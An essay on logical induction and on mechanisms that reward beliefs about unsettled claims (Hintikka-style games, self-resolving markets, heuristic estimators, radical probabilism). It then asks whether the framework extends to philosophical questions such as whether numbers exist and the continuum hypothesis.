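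Some claims can be bet on with only a small change to the share. "Bob will die" is verifiable, so a share can pay $1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is only falsifiable, so its share pays $1 immediately, and the holder must return it if Bob dies. Neither kind of share works for the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes, because finding more pairs never confirms it and a long gap between pairs never refutes it.

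Logicians sort such claims by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. A Σ₁ claim has the form "there is an x such that...", and a Π₁ claim has the form "for every x...". In both, a finite calculation decides the rest for any given x. A Σ₂ claim starts with "there is" and continues with "for every", a Π₂ claim does the reverse, and so on. Goldbach's conjecture is Π₁ and the twin prime conjecture is Π₂.

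Checking a finite part of a higher claim each day can give the wrong answer every day. For example, the Σ₂ claim that some number is at least as large as every number is false. But a program that checked only the numbers up to 100 on day 100 would find it true, because 100 is at least as large as all the others. The same happens in every finite range, so a share that paid according to these checks would be worth $1 every day.

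Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no rule solves the whole problem. For any class of sentences that includes all the Σ₄ or all the Π₄ ones, no program can give each share a daily value that approaches $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false. This is because "the value approaches $1" is a Π₃ statement: for every margin, there is a day after which the value always stays within that margin of $1. If a program did this for all Σ₄ sentences, one Π₃ formula would define truth for them, which a refinement of Tarski's theorem rules out.

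A tighter version of the argument applies two levels lower. If a value approaches either $1 or zero, then it approaches $1 exactly when it rises above 50 cents infinitely often. This condition is a Π₂ statement, and no Π₂ formula defines truth for all Σ₂ sentences. The obstacle therefore appears at the same level as the claim about the largest number.

### Paying the winner of a game

Since no rule can pay out on truth itself, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh pay the winner of a game about the sentence, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. One player, Verifier, defends the sentence, and the other, Falsifier, attacks it. When the sentence starts with "there is", Verifier has to name a finite set of candidates. When it starts with "for every", Falsifier names a finite set of challenges. The players continue until only a finite calculation remains. Verifier wins $1 if it comes out true, and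 Falsifier wins $1 otherwise.

For the twin prime conjecture, Falsifier might name 1,000. Verifier then has to find a larger pair of twin primes, such as 1,019 and 1,021. If the conjecture is true, a program that keeps searching until it finds a pair wins every time. For the claim that there is a largest number, Verifier has to move first, and Falsifier can always win by naming a larger number, such as 51 if she names 50.

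Traders in this market buy and sell the right to play a game. A share in "there is an x such that P(x)" lets its holder exchange it for a share in a finite list such as "P(3) or P(8)". A share in "for every x, P(x)" obliges its holder to accept whatever finite list the opponent chooses. The traders are polynomial-time programs that both trade and play, and each can spend only its own money. The price of a sentence is the one at which traders buy equal numbers of shares in the sentence and in its negation. The two groups of buyers then play against each other. Together they win exactly as many games as they lose, so neither the traders as a whole nor any single trader can get rich.

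Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh derive from this that the price of every sentence converges, and that it converges to $1 if some program playing Verifier beats every program playing Falsifier. The second result gives a constructive notion of truth, since it rewards a sentence only if someone can compute the moves that defend it.

Verifier has a computable winning strategy for every true Σ₃ sentence, because a program can have the first candidate built in and search for the rest of its answers. Π₃ is the lowest level at which some true sentences have no such strategy. One example is the claim that for every program there is a number of steps after which, if it has not halted, it never will. The claim is true, but no program can always name that number, because doing so would solve the halting problem. Falsifier has no computable winning strategy either. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge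 that their theorem implies only that the price of such a sentence converges.

However, the second result cannot hold as stated if a program computes the prices. For every Σ₂ sentence, one side has a computable winning strategy, so the result would imply that the prices approach the truth about all Σ₂ sentences. No computable sequence of values can do that.

The proof has a gap when a player never moves. The rules let a player pass so that it has time to compute its answer, and they set no deadline. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true and a trader buys shares in it for 40 cents. The trader wins if Falsifier names any even number, so Falsifier's best reply is to name none. The game then never ends, and the trader never gets its dollar. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count only cash when deciding whether a trader exploits the market, so this trader does not exploit it. Their own proof of convergence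 uses a trader that never plays. A deadline would force Falsifier to move, but it would also defeat a Verifier that needs a very long search to find the next pair of twin primes.

A real market would have another difficulty, which they do discuss. Playing one side may take far more computation than playing the other, and buyers would pay less for the harder side even if they thought it was true. The suggested remedy is to sell the strategies separately, so that the cost of playing can be added back to the price.

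### Letting a later participant settle the bet

The game still ends in a calculation that anyone can check, but many questions can't be settled by one, such as whether a past policy caused a fall in unemployment. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying people according to what a later participant thinks.

Participants arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts, and states a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else gets a payment that depends on the final forecast. If the previous forecast was q₀, a participant's own forecast is q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is

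r · ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

The formula rewards people for moving the forecast towards its final value. Suppose someone moves it from 50% to 80%. She earns 0.33 if the final forecast is 90% and loses 0.50 if it is 30%. She maximizes her expected payment by reporting what she expects the final forecast to be.

A participant can gain by lying if the lie influences the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a participant whose private information could make a claim either 49% or 99% likely. He learns that it is 49% likely but reports 99%. The next participant has almost no information, believes him, and also reports about 99%. If his payment depends only on scoring his forecast against hers, he scores about −0.06 for lying and would have scored −0.69 for telling the truth, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain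 forecasts that agree.

Their remedy is to put many people between a participant and the final forecast. Each contributes independent information, so the effect of a lie gradually fades. Suppose everyone gets a private hint that is correct 70% of the time. According to their formulas, 45 later participants guarantee that someone's expectation of the final forecast is within one percentage point of her own belief, even if she lies. Only six are needed to make honesty her best strategy. This is because there are only two possible hints, so her only credible lie is to claim the opposite one, and that lie is too large to be profitable.

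Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that the participants start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly by Bayes' theorem and do not mind risk. It also assumes that their hints are independent once the truth is fixed, so two people may have the same misleading hint by coincidence, but not because they read the same book.

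Repeating the opening forecast is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by deviating if they expect everyone else to repeat it. Srinivasan and colleagues cannot eliminate this outcome, but their formula pays nothing for it, so participants would prefer the honest equilibrium. It is harder to discourage people from swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no". If the market opens at 50% and everyone reports 20% when they believe 80%, they all earn the same as they would by telling the truth. In a variant that scores each forecast against one a fixed number of steps later, participants can each earn an infinite payment by alternating between 0% and 100% if the number of steps is even.

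*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) includes two objections. The first is that the design is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, so calling it a market is misleading. The second is that a market that settles at its own final price is a bubble, because nothing outside it gives the shares any value. Researchers who ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate got tired of waiting for the replications and paid out at the final prices, which correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. But the traders thought they were in an ordinary market, so this result doesn't show how accurate people would be if they knew that only the final price would count.

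Srinivasan and colleagues can answer the charge that the market is a bubble, provided that their assumptions hold. The final forecast carries information about the truth because each participant's hint does, and the market only has to collect the hints.

### Testing promises of reward

Another approach, from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), replaces sentences with decisions. An agent faces a series of choices and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each, but never learns what reward the other options would have given. Each hypothesis available to the agent specifies a recommended option and the reward the agent should get for choosing it. The agent also makes its own estimate of its reward.

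In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent can reject it only for a bad record. The agent builds this record by following the hypothesis's advice and adding up the reward received minus the reward promised. If the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis forever, that total must fall without limit.

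For example, suppose the agent chooses each day between a fixed payment and a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.9. After 100 tests the agent has earned about 50 of the promised 90, so the hypothesis's record is about −40 and the agent may reject it. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. After 100 tests its record is about +1, and it keeps improving, so the agent cannot go on rejecting it. The agent must therefore eventually expect at least 0.49 every day, and the same reasoning holds for any amount below one half. When the fixed payment is 0.6, a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.6 always earns what it promises. The agent therefore learns to take the fixed payment when it is more than one half and the digit when it is less.

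Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. The hypotheses bid for control in an auction, and none can bid more money than it has. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. In this example, the allowances in round n total about 1.64/n, which shrinks over time and so hardly affects the agent's estimates. But each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so a hypothesis that runs out of money can always bid again later. In logical induction, by contrast, Budgeter permanently stops a trader once it has spent its budget.

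The theory handles some choices that standard decision theory cannot. In one, the first option pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about itself would face a contradiction, since it would always prefer the option it was not going to take. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues learns that choosing the second option pays nothing, so it takes the first almost every time.

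Because the rewards in this theory are real, hypotheses cannot earn them just by agreeing with each other. But the theory requires a reward in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues do not claim that it helps with a single unsettled question, and they argue that no theory could tell people in practice at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. An agent could learn, for instance, which methods of mathematical research lead to published proofs, but its rewards would depend on those proofs.

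The rewards also don't determine a unique outcome when two such agents play each other. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that pairs of their agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each agent more than this guarantee. So one pair may end up cooperating while another does barely better than mutual defection, even though both pairs meet the criterion.

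"Logical Induction" considers combining a logical inductor's probabilities with the usual rule of maximizing expected reward. This fails because the inductor's beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an option it never takes need not be sensible. The paper leaves open whether its criterion can be strengthened to also make beliefs coherent.

### Judging arguments instead of bets

A mathematician estimates how many twin primes there are by giving an argument, not by betting with anyone. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask for a program that could judge such arguments when they fall short of proof.

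The arguments they study assume that if nobody knows of any connection between two events, their probabilities can be multiplied. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, then for x near N both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)². Between 10,000 and 10,100, that is about one chance in a hundred for each x, so the expected number of twin prime pairs is about one. Over all numbers, the expected total grows without limit, which suggests that the twin prime conjecture is true.

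The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Predictions of this kind have to be revised when someone notices a connection between the two numbers. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimated number of pairs by about 30%. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number of similar size.

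Fermat's Last Theorem shows how such an estimate changes as arguments accumulate. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and accounting for the multiples of any solution, which are also solutions, lowers it to 1.4%. The uneven spread of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and their remainders after division by 5 raise it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the chance of a solution to less than 0.01%.

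For n = 3, the method fails badly. It predicts that a solution almost certainly exists, with about three expected for a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. This is because an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimate drops from nearly 100% to zero.

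Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a question and any set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. Its estimate of a constant should be the constant itself, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates of the terms. It should accept proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and return the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should also treat two quantities as independent unless an argument connects them. They know of no program that has all six properties.

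Even in small logical circuits, treating intermediate results as independent can give the wrong probability. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, the output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate results is 1. Each of these is 1 with probability 3/8, so treating them as independent gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two results depend on a common input. A program could keep track of which results are connected, but the best version they have found sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

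An estimator of this kind replaces the payout with a standard for arguments. Once the program has seen a good argument for an estimate, the estimate should stay roughly where it is, whatever other arguments people add. This is a much stronger requirement than that one person's opinion stop changing, because opponents may choose the other arguments. Christiano and colleagues cannot define a bad argument directly, so they propose to test programs on cases where a large change in the estimate would astonish experts. The test therefore relies on what the experts already believe.

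A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1 and nobody knows which, so the best estimate of their sum is zero. If someone proves that A is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone could deliberately mislead the program by choosing which true facts to reveal.

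A logical inductor would come to trust arguments like the one for twin primes only after seeing them predict other results correctly. Christiano and colleagues see themselves in that position. They have noticed that this kind of argument works and now want to know why. They sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they had to judge their own arguments.

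### Trading against one's own later opinion

The last proposal needs no outside judge. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) revives a philosophy that Richard Jeffrey began developing in the 1950s. Jeffrey dropped the usual requirements that a rational person change her beliefs only by observing something, becoming certain of it, and applying Bayes' theorem. He kept the requirement that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against her.

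His reason was that the standard argument for Bayes' theorem gives the bookmaker too much information. Suppose a person thinks B is 50% likely and A is 60% likely if B is true. The bookmaker knows she will rate A at only 40% if she learns B. He sells her a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents, with a refund if B turns out false. He also buys from her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if B is false. If B is true, he buys a $1 ticket on A from her for 40 cents, which cancels the one he sold. He gains 20 cents on A and loses 5 cents on the other ticket, for a profit of 15 cents. If B is false, he gains 5 cents.

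The trick works only because he knows what she will think. If her later probability might be 80%, he could have to pay 80 cents for the ticket he needs. Demski concludes that a person must follow Bayes' theorem if she knows in advance how she will respond to new evidence. Otherwise she is free to change her mind, for instance because she has had longer to think.

Jeffrey also allowed uncertain evidence. If thinking changes her probability for B to p, and her opinions about what follows from B stay the same, then her new probability for A is

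p × P(A, given B) + (1 − p) × P(A, given not B).

Suppose a quick test makes a reasoner 95% sure that a large number is prime. She thinks a code based on the number is 90% likely to be secure if it is prime and 10% likely if it is not. She should now be 86% sure that the code is secure (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86), even though the test has not made her certain of anything.

The remaining bets use only her own prices on different days. One of them profits from a price that keeps rising and falling, and this is the trade that forces a logical inductor's prices to converge. Demski takes this to show that a rational person may change her mind in almost any way on a given day, but that her opinion has to settle eventually.

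Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a person is sure that a coin lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time and considers both equally likely, but the coin is fair. When heads are one ahead, she is 67% sure of the higher figure, and when tails are one ahead, she is 33% sure of it. The lead keeps changing, so her probability passes through these values infinitely often. A person who watched her own record would notice the pattern and stay close to 50%. Someone following Bayes' theorem can do this only if her original list of hypotheses includes a suitable one, and no list can include every hypothesis.

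In Demski's view, the opinion a person eventually settles on takes the place of an objective answer, and the purpose of reasoning is to reach it quickly. Logical inductors similarly trust their own later prices. But this standard doesn't distinguish a person who settles on the wrong answer from one who settles on the right answer. *Radical Probabilism* also contains no procedure for deciding what to think next.

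### What a lasting mistake costs

The difference between rewarding truth, agreement and stability is clearest when a whole community is wrong. Suppose everyone gives a false claim a probability of 90%, and no amount of discussion would change this.

In the verification-falsification game, a community that bets on a false claim loses money if one outsider knows how to win. If the claim is that every even number has some property, and the outsider knows an exception, he plays Falsifier, names the exception and collects the money, however confident the community is. This works only if the game ends in a statement that a person can check by calculation. "Numbers exist" never reaches such a statement, so neither player has a last move.

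In a self-resolving market, the outsider can profit from being right only if he convinces the people who come after him. If he moves the forecast from 90% to 10% and it returns to 90%, he loses 1.76, and the person who moves it back gains 1.76. Srinivasan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that people have independent hints, since a large group with such hints would almost never agree on something false. That assumption is reasonable for people who each saw a different part of an event, but much less so for people who learned a subject from the same teachers.

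If the mistake leads Oesterheld and colleagues' agent to choose badly, the agent loses reward and learns to choose differently. If no choice depends on the claim, it loses nothing. A heuristic estimator would abandon the claim as soon as anyone supplied a good enough argument, however few people accepted it, but it gives nobody a reason to look for one. Under Jeffrey's rules, no bookmaker can exploit the community, since its prices no longer move.

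| Substitute for the payout | What it rewards | When it penalises a lasting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a game about the sentence | Truth, if someone can compute the winning moves and the opponent has to move | An opponent knows a winning strategy |
| The forecast of a later participant | Agreement, which follows the truth if people's information is independent | Enough later participants have better information |
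| Rewards for decisions | Accurate promises about rewards | The mistake leads to worse rewards |
| A standard for arguments | Stability when people add further arguments | Someone finds a strong enough argument |
| Trades against one's own later opinion | Stability of one person's beliefs | Never |

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest connecting an unsettled claim to settled ones. No future observation will show directly whether Bob committed a crime long ago. But if he did, it is more likely that someone will find evidence of his wrongdoing, or that an employer who hires him will find office supplies missing. Traders could bet on those outcomes, and the claim about the crime would be worth having because it sums up what they have in common. Such a market would need a way to decide which unobservable claims are worth having and then settle the bets on them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh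 have no design for one, and they think building it would amount to building an intelligent agent.

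## Arguments for and against extending the model from mathematics to philosophy

No proposed payout rule rewards a person for being right about whether numbers exist, so the case for using logical induction in philosophy has to be indirect. It depends on two claims: that the criterion captures much of good mathematical reasoning, and that philosophy is enough like mathematics for the same standard to apply. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second is much harder to establish.

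### One criterion, ten consequences

The seventeen requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues collected come from people who were working on quite different problems. The requirement of calibration goes back at least to Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century. Around 1900, David Hilbert and other mathematicians were looking for a logic that could justify confidence in its own methods. Carnap argued against being certain of claims that have not been proved. Jaakko Hintikka, who studied the logic of knowledge, proposed in 1962 that a person who knows something should also know that she knows it.

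| | Requirement | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability | A program can carry out the method | Built in |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Long-run beliefs obey the laws of probability | Derived |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Related claims get compatible probabilities before any proof | Derived |
| 4 | Statistical patterns | A claim gets the rate at which similar claims are true | Derived |
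| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the claims rated at 30% are true | Derived |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without proof | Derived |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Positive probability for any consistent theory a program can list | Derived |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Predictions that eventually match Solomonoff's ideal method | Derived |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Usable conditional probabilities | Derived |
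| 10 | Introspection | Accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs | Derived |
| 11 | Self-trust | Confidence in one's later beliefs | Derived |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No practical way to make a Dutch book | Built in |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Certainty about a general claim as all its instances come in | Not met |
| 14 | Efficiency | A method fast enough to use | Not met |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Effort directed at the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
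| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about impossible situations | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence | Credit for a new theory that explains known facts | Unclear |

The argument for the criterion is that a rule about betting implies ten requirements with no obvious connection to betting. People defend Bayesian probability in the same way, by pointing out that many sensible rules follow from the single demand that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against the reasoner. This is evidence for the criterion, since there is no reason to expect an arbitrary criterion to imply both that a reasoner should assign a 10% probability to a remote digit of pi being 7 and that she should trust her later opinions.

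The count of ten makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is, since the same people drew up the list and the criterion, and some items are stronger or weaker versions of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure that introspection is desirable, because a person might reasonably know things without knowing that she knows them. The failures also differ in seriousness, because every computable method with coherent limits has to give up Gaifman inductivity, whereas a better method might well be faster.

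Garrabrant and colleagues conclude only that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts with limited powers of deduction. Critch (2016), a co-author, goes a little further in a talk abstract, describing the algorithm as a candidate model for defining good reasoning when computation is limited. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. None of these sources applies it to philosophy.

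The definitions would allow an extension to philosophy, since the basic claims need not be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reserving some basic claims for webcam pixels and others for mathematics, so that a single inductor could reason about both. Someone could reserve a third group for philosophy.

The two requirements marked unclear matter more in philosophy than in mathematics. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false would have said that a certain kind of elliptic curve would have to exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the answer in formal logic has been that everything follows, including 1=2. Philosophers often ask what would follow from assumptions that may be impossible. Many of them think that numbers, if they exist, exist necessarily, so asking what the world would be like without numbers may mean asking about something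 impossible. An inductor's answers are likely to be reasonable until someone refutes the assumption, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this, and after a refutation the assumption's price falls to zero. Philosophy suits the model better than mathematics in one respect, because a philosophical claim that no list ever refutes keeps a positive price, so an inductor can continue to reason from it.

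The problem of old evidence gives less support for extending the model to philosophy. Philosophers mostly invent theories to explain things that everybody already knew, as Einstein did with the orbit of Mercury. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in what it has already seen, which Garrabrant and colleagues count as a weak solution to the problem. But it finds its "theories" by running through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns, so the model doesn't explain how anyone comes up with a good theory.

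### Arguments as a source of feedback

Philosophers do prove things, though they have no list of theorems. Millgram (2011), in *Relativism, Coherence, and the Problems of Philosophy*, asks whether there is any reason to think that philosophical problems can be solved. He finds that the established results are either negative (some view is false or won't work) or conditional (if one claim is true, so is another). Millgram sees this record as cause for pessimism, but a logical inductor can learn from both kinds of result.

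Take an argument associated with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam:

- A: People should believe in whatever their best scientific theories cannot do without.
- B: Their best scientific theories cannot do without numbers.
- C: People should believe that numbers exist.

Logic alone establishes "if A and B, then C", so this sentence can go on the list. It rules out one of the eight combinations of truth values. Suppose a market prices A at 80 cents, B at 70 and C at 10. A trader can sell a share each of A and B and buy one of C, which leaves him with $1.40. In the worst plausible world he owes $1, so he gains at least 40 cents. To stop him from repeating the trade, the market needs prices that satisfy

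P(A) + P(B) − P(C) ≤ 1.

The inductor can raise the price of C to 50 cents, lower the price of A or B, or do a little of each. Philosophers have responded in all these ways. Quine accepted the conclusion, Hartry Field denied B and rebuilt part of physics without numbers, and Penelope Maddy has questioned A. The argument rules out one combination of views but gives no reason to prefer any of the others.

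Enough arguments could greatly narrow the choice among philosophical positions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers. If each new argument ruled out an eighth of the remaining combinations, about 104 arguments would leave only one. Philosophers have produced far more arguments than that, but many rule out the same combinations, and people often disagree about whether an argument is valid, because a word may change its meaning between the premises and the conclusion.

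Another way to supply feedback is to add the results of reflection to the list. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops Hacking's weaker version of Bayesianism along these lines. On this account, a world is "personally possible" for someone if nothing she has seen, worked out or thought through has ruled it out. Some philosophers, such as Declan Smithies, still hold that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, while Hacking, Jeffrey, Daniel Garber and Gaifman looked for ways to relax the requirement for ordinary people.

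Pettigrew gives the example of a logic student who has just learned to use truth tables. Her teacher asks her about Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p), then p", which has four rows in its table. She can rationally doubt the law before she begins, and she becomes more confident as each row comes out true. After the fourth row, worlds in which the law fails are no longer personally possible for her. Pettigrew thinks philosophical reflection can have the same effect. Someone who comes to accept by reflection that every claim is either true or has a true negation rules out the worlds in which this fails.

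Pettigrew deliberately leaves open what it takes to rule a world out. One option he mentions is to require a reliable method, one that tends not to eliminate the actual world. The student's teacher can check whether truth tables are reliable by comparing their results with those of other methods for testing the same formulas. Checking the reliability of philosophical reflection would also require another way to find the answers, but philosophers turn to reflection because they lack one.

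### What an inductor learns from a wrong list

Suppose the deductive process lists claims that a panel of philosophers has agreed on after long discussion, which its definition permits. If the panel makes mistakes but never contradicts itself, the inductor becomes very good at predicting what the panel will accept. By provability induction, its prices for an easily generated series of claims that the panel will accept approach $1 before the panel considers them. If a tenth of those claims are false, the inductor prices the false ones near $1 too. A trader who recognises the false claims and sells them loses money, because once the panel has accepted them they are true in every plausible world.

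If the panel changes its mind even once, the result is worse, because all the guarantees become empty. The list never shrinks, so it would then contain both a claim and its negation, and no world would be plausible from that day on. A trader's winnings would count only for the days before, when he held a finite number of shares. No trader could therefore exploit any market, and every sequence of prices, however foolish, would satisfy the criterion.

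A more careful list would record only that the panel accepted a claim on a certain day, which stays true even if the panel later rejects the claim. The inductor could then predict the votes accurately and still assign almost any probability to the claims themselves, just as inductors can assign different probabilities to any basic sentence that doesn't appear in their axioms. To infer from the votes whether the claims are true, the list also needs an entry about how reliable the panel is.

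One reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* similarly proposed relying on agreement. He suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, checking them against human reasoning and each other, and acting on answers that most of the models found acceptable. Dai replied that this could easily miss errors, because all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has recognised yet. He preferred to bring together the best thinkers in a safe setting with no time pressure, although their conclusions would be equally unchecked.

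Philosophers who expect to revise their judgments have a method for it. Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that people justify rules of inference by their fit with the particular inferences they accept, and particular inferences by their fit with the rules, and that they may amend either. John Rawls applied the idea to justice and named the outcome reflective equilibrium. Modeling this method in a market would mean treating considered judgments as prices and putting only the logical relations between judgments and principles on the list. A contradiction between two judgments would then change prices without making the list inconsistent.

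This is perhaps the most natural way to read philosophy as logical induction, but the usual objection to reflective equilibrium applies equally to it. Richard Brandt argued that convictions with no credibility of their own do not gain any by being made to fit together. Two logical inductors with the same relations on their lists can also reach different equilibria.

### Disputed axioms

Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, but philosophers often dispute their starting points. Closure under conditioning partly answers this objection, because an inductor can take on any consistent assumptions and reason well from them. In Yuan's mathematical example, someone who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic and later comes to believe that they are consistent can condition on that belief. Her probability then shifts away from the structures in which the axioms lead to a contradiction.

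A philosopher could likewise condition on rival theories of ethics and combine the results. Suppose she gives three theories probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a claim about promises is 90% likely on the first, 20% on the second and 50% on the third. Her probability for the claim is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 61%. A colleague who agrees with her about what each theory implies, but gives the theories 20%, 60% and 20%, arrives at 40%. Conditioning doesn't resolve their original disagreement, which was about how probable each theory is.

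Disputes about logic itself are harder to handle this way. Pettigrew notes that Robbie Williams has extended Hacking's approach to people who are unsure which logic is correct. A logical inductor does not represent this uncertainty, since every plausible world obeys the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not". Conditioning on an assumption cannot introduce a world where those rules fail.

### The continuum hypothesis

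The continuum hypothesis is as precise as any statement in mathematics, but mathematicians argue about it much as philosophers do. Two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off exactly, and Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that, by this measure, there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is his conjecture that no collection has a size in between. Kurt Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

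Garrabrant and colleagues remark that their algorithm, connected to a program that proves theorems from ZFC, develops accurate beliefs about all set-theoretic claims. This is too generous in the case of the continuum hypothesis. By their own non-dogmatism theorem, the probability the algorithm assigns to the hypothesis converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not converge to the truth value, if there is one.

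The inductor does learn how the hypothesis relates to possible new axioms. One candidate, written V = L, restricts sets to those that can be built up step by step from explicit definitions, and it implies the continuum hypothesis. Another, the proper forcing axiom, implies that the hypothesis is false. In the limit, therefore,

P(V = L) ≤ P(continuum hypothesis) ≤ 1 − P(proper forcing axiom).

If the inductor gives V = L a probability of 5% and the proper forcing axiom 25%, its probability for the continuum hypothesis must lie between 5% and 75%, because V = L implies the hypothesis and the proper forcing axiom refutes it. Narrowing the range requires a reason to prefer one axiom to another.

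Gödel suggested in 1947 that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and make so many problems easier, that mathematicians would have to accept it as physicists accept a well-established theory. He expected new axioms to show that the continuum hypothesis is false.

A logical inductor can temporarily reward an axiom for its consequences. Suppose it gives an axiom X a probability of 20% and a claim T a probability of 50%, and X is already known to imply T. When T is proved, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of X to 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. But the proof of T used only ZFC, and adding an axiom to ZFC preserves all of its theorems, so the rivals of X also imply T, even if the inductor's probabilities did not yet reflect this. The list of proved theorems can eliminate an axiom that contradicts ZFC, but it can't eliminate either of two rivals that are both consistent with ZFC.

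Gödel's idea of judging axioms by their consequences works better for consequences that ZFC cannot prove. Large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite collections exist, imply that ZFC is consistent. A computer can check proofs from ZFC one after another without finding a contradiction, and many set theorists regard this as evidence for the stronger axioms. This evidence counts only partly in a logical inductor, because the inductor lacks Gaifman inductivity. Counting it fully would still not settle the continuum hypothesis, since Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that the standard large cardinal axioms leave it open.

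Expert opinion has also been an unsteady guide. Hugh Woodin, a leading set theorist, argued against the continuum hypothesis in 2001 and about ten years later was developing an axiom that would make it true. Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that knowing how the hypothesis holds in some and fails in others already answers the question. Solomon Feferman doubted that the question is definite enough to have an answer. A logical inductor cannot represent the difference between Gödel's view and Feferman's. In both cases it gives the hypothesis a probability between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is either true or false in each of its worlds.

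### A language that changes

A logical inductor starts with a fixed language, while much of the progress in philosophy comes from new concepts. Corfield raised a version of this problem for mathematics in the discussion under Yuan's post. He thinks that mathematicians' degrees of belief depend largely on analogies, which they often notice before anyone has a theory to explain them. His example is how Leonhard Euler found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. Euler knew that

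sin x / x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − …

and that this expression is zero at π, 2π, 3π and so on, and at their negatives. He treated it like an ordinary polynomial, which can be written as a product of factors, one for each root:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Matching the terms in x² gives 1/6 = (1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), so the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. A theorem of Karl Weierstrass justifies the step, but it belongs to a framework that Euler did not have.

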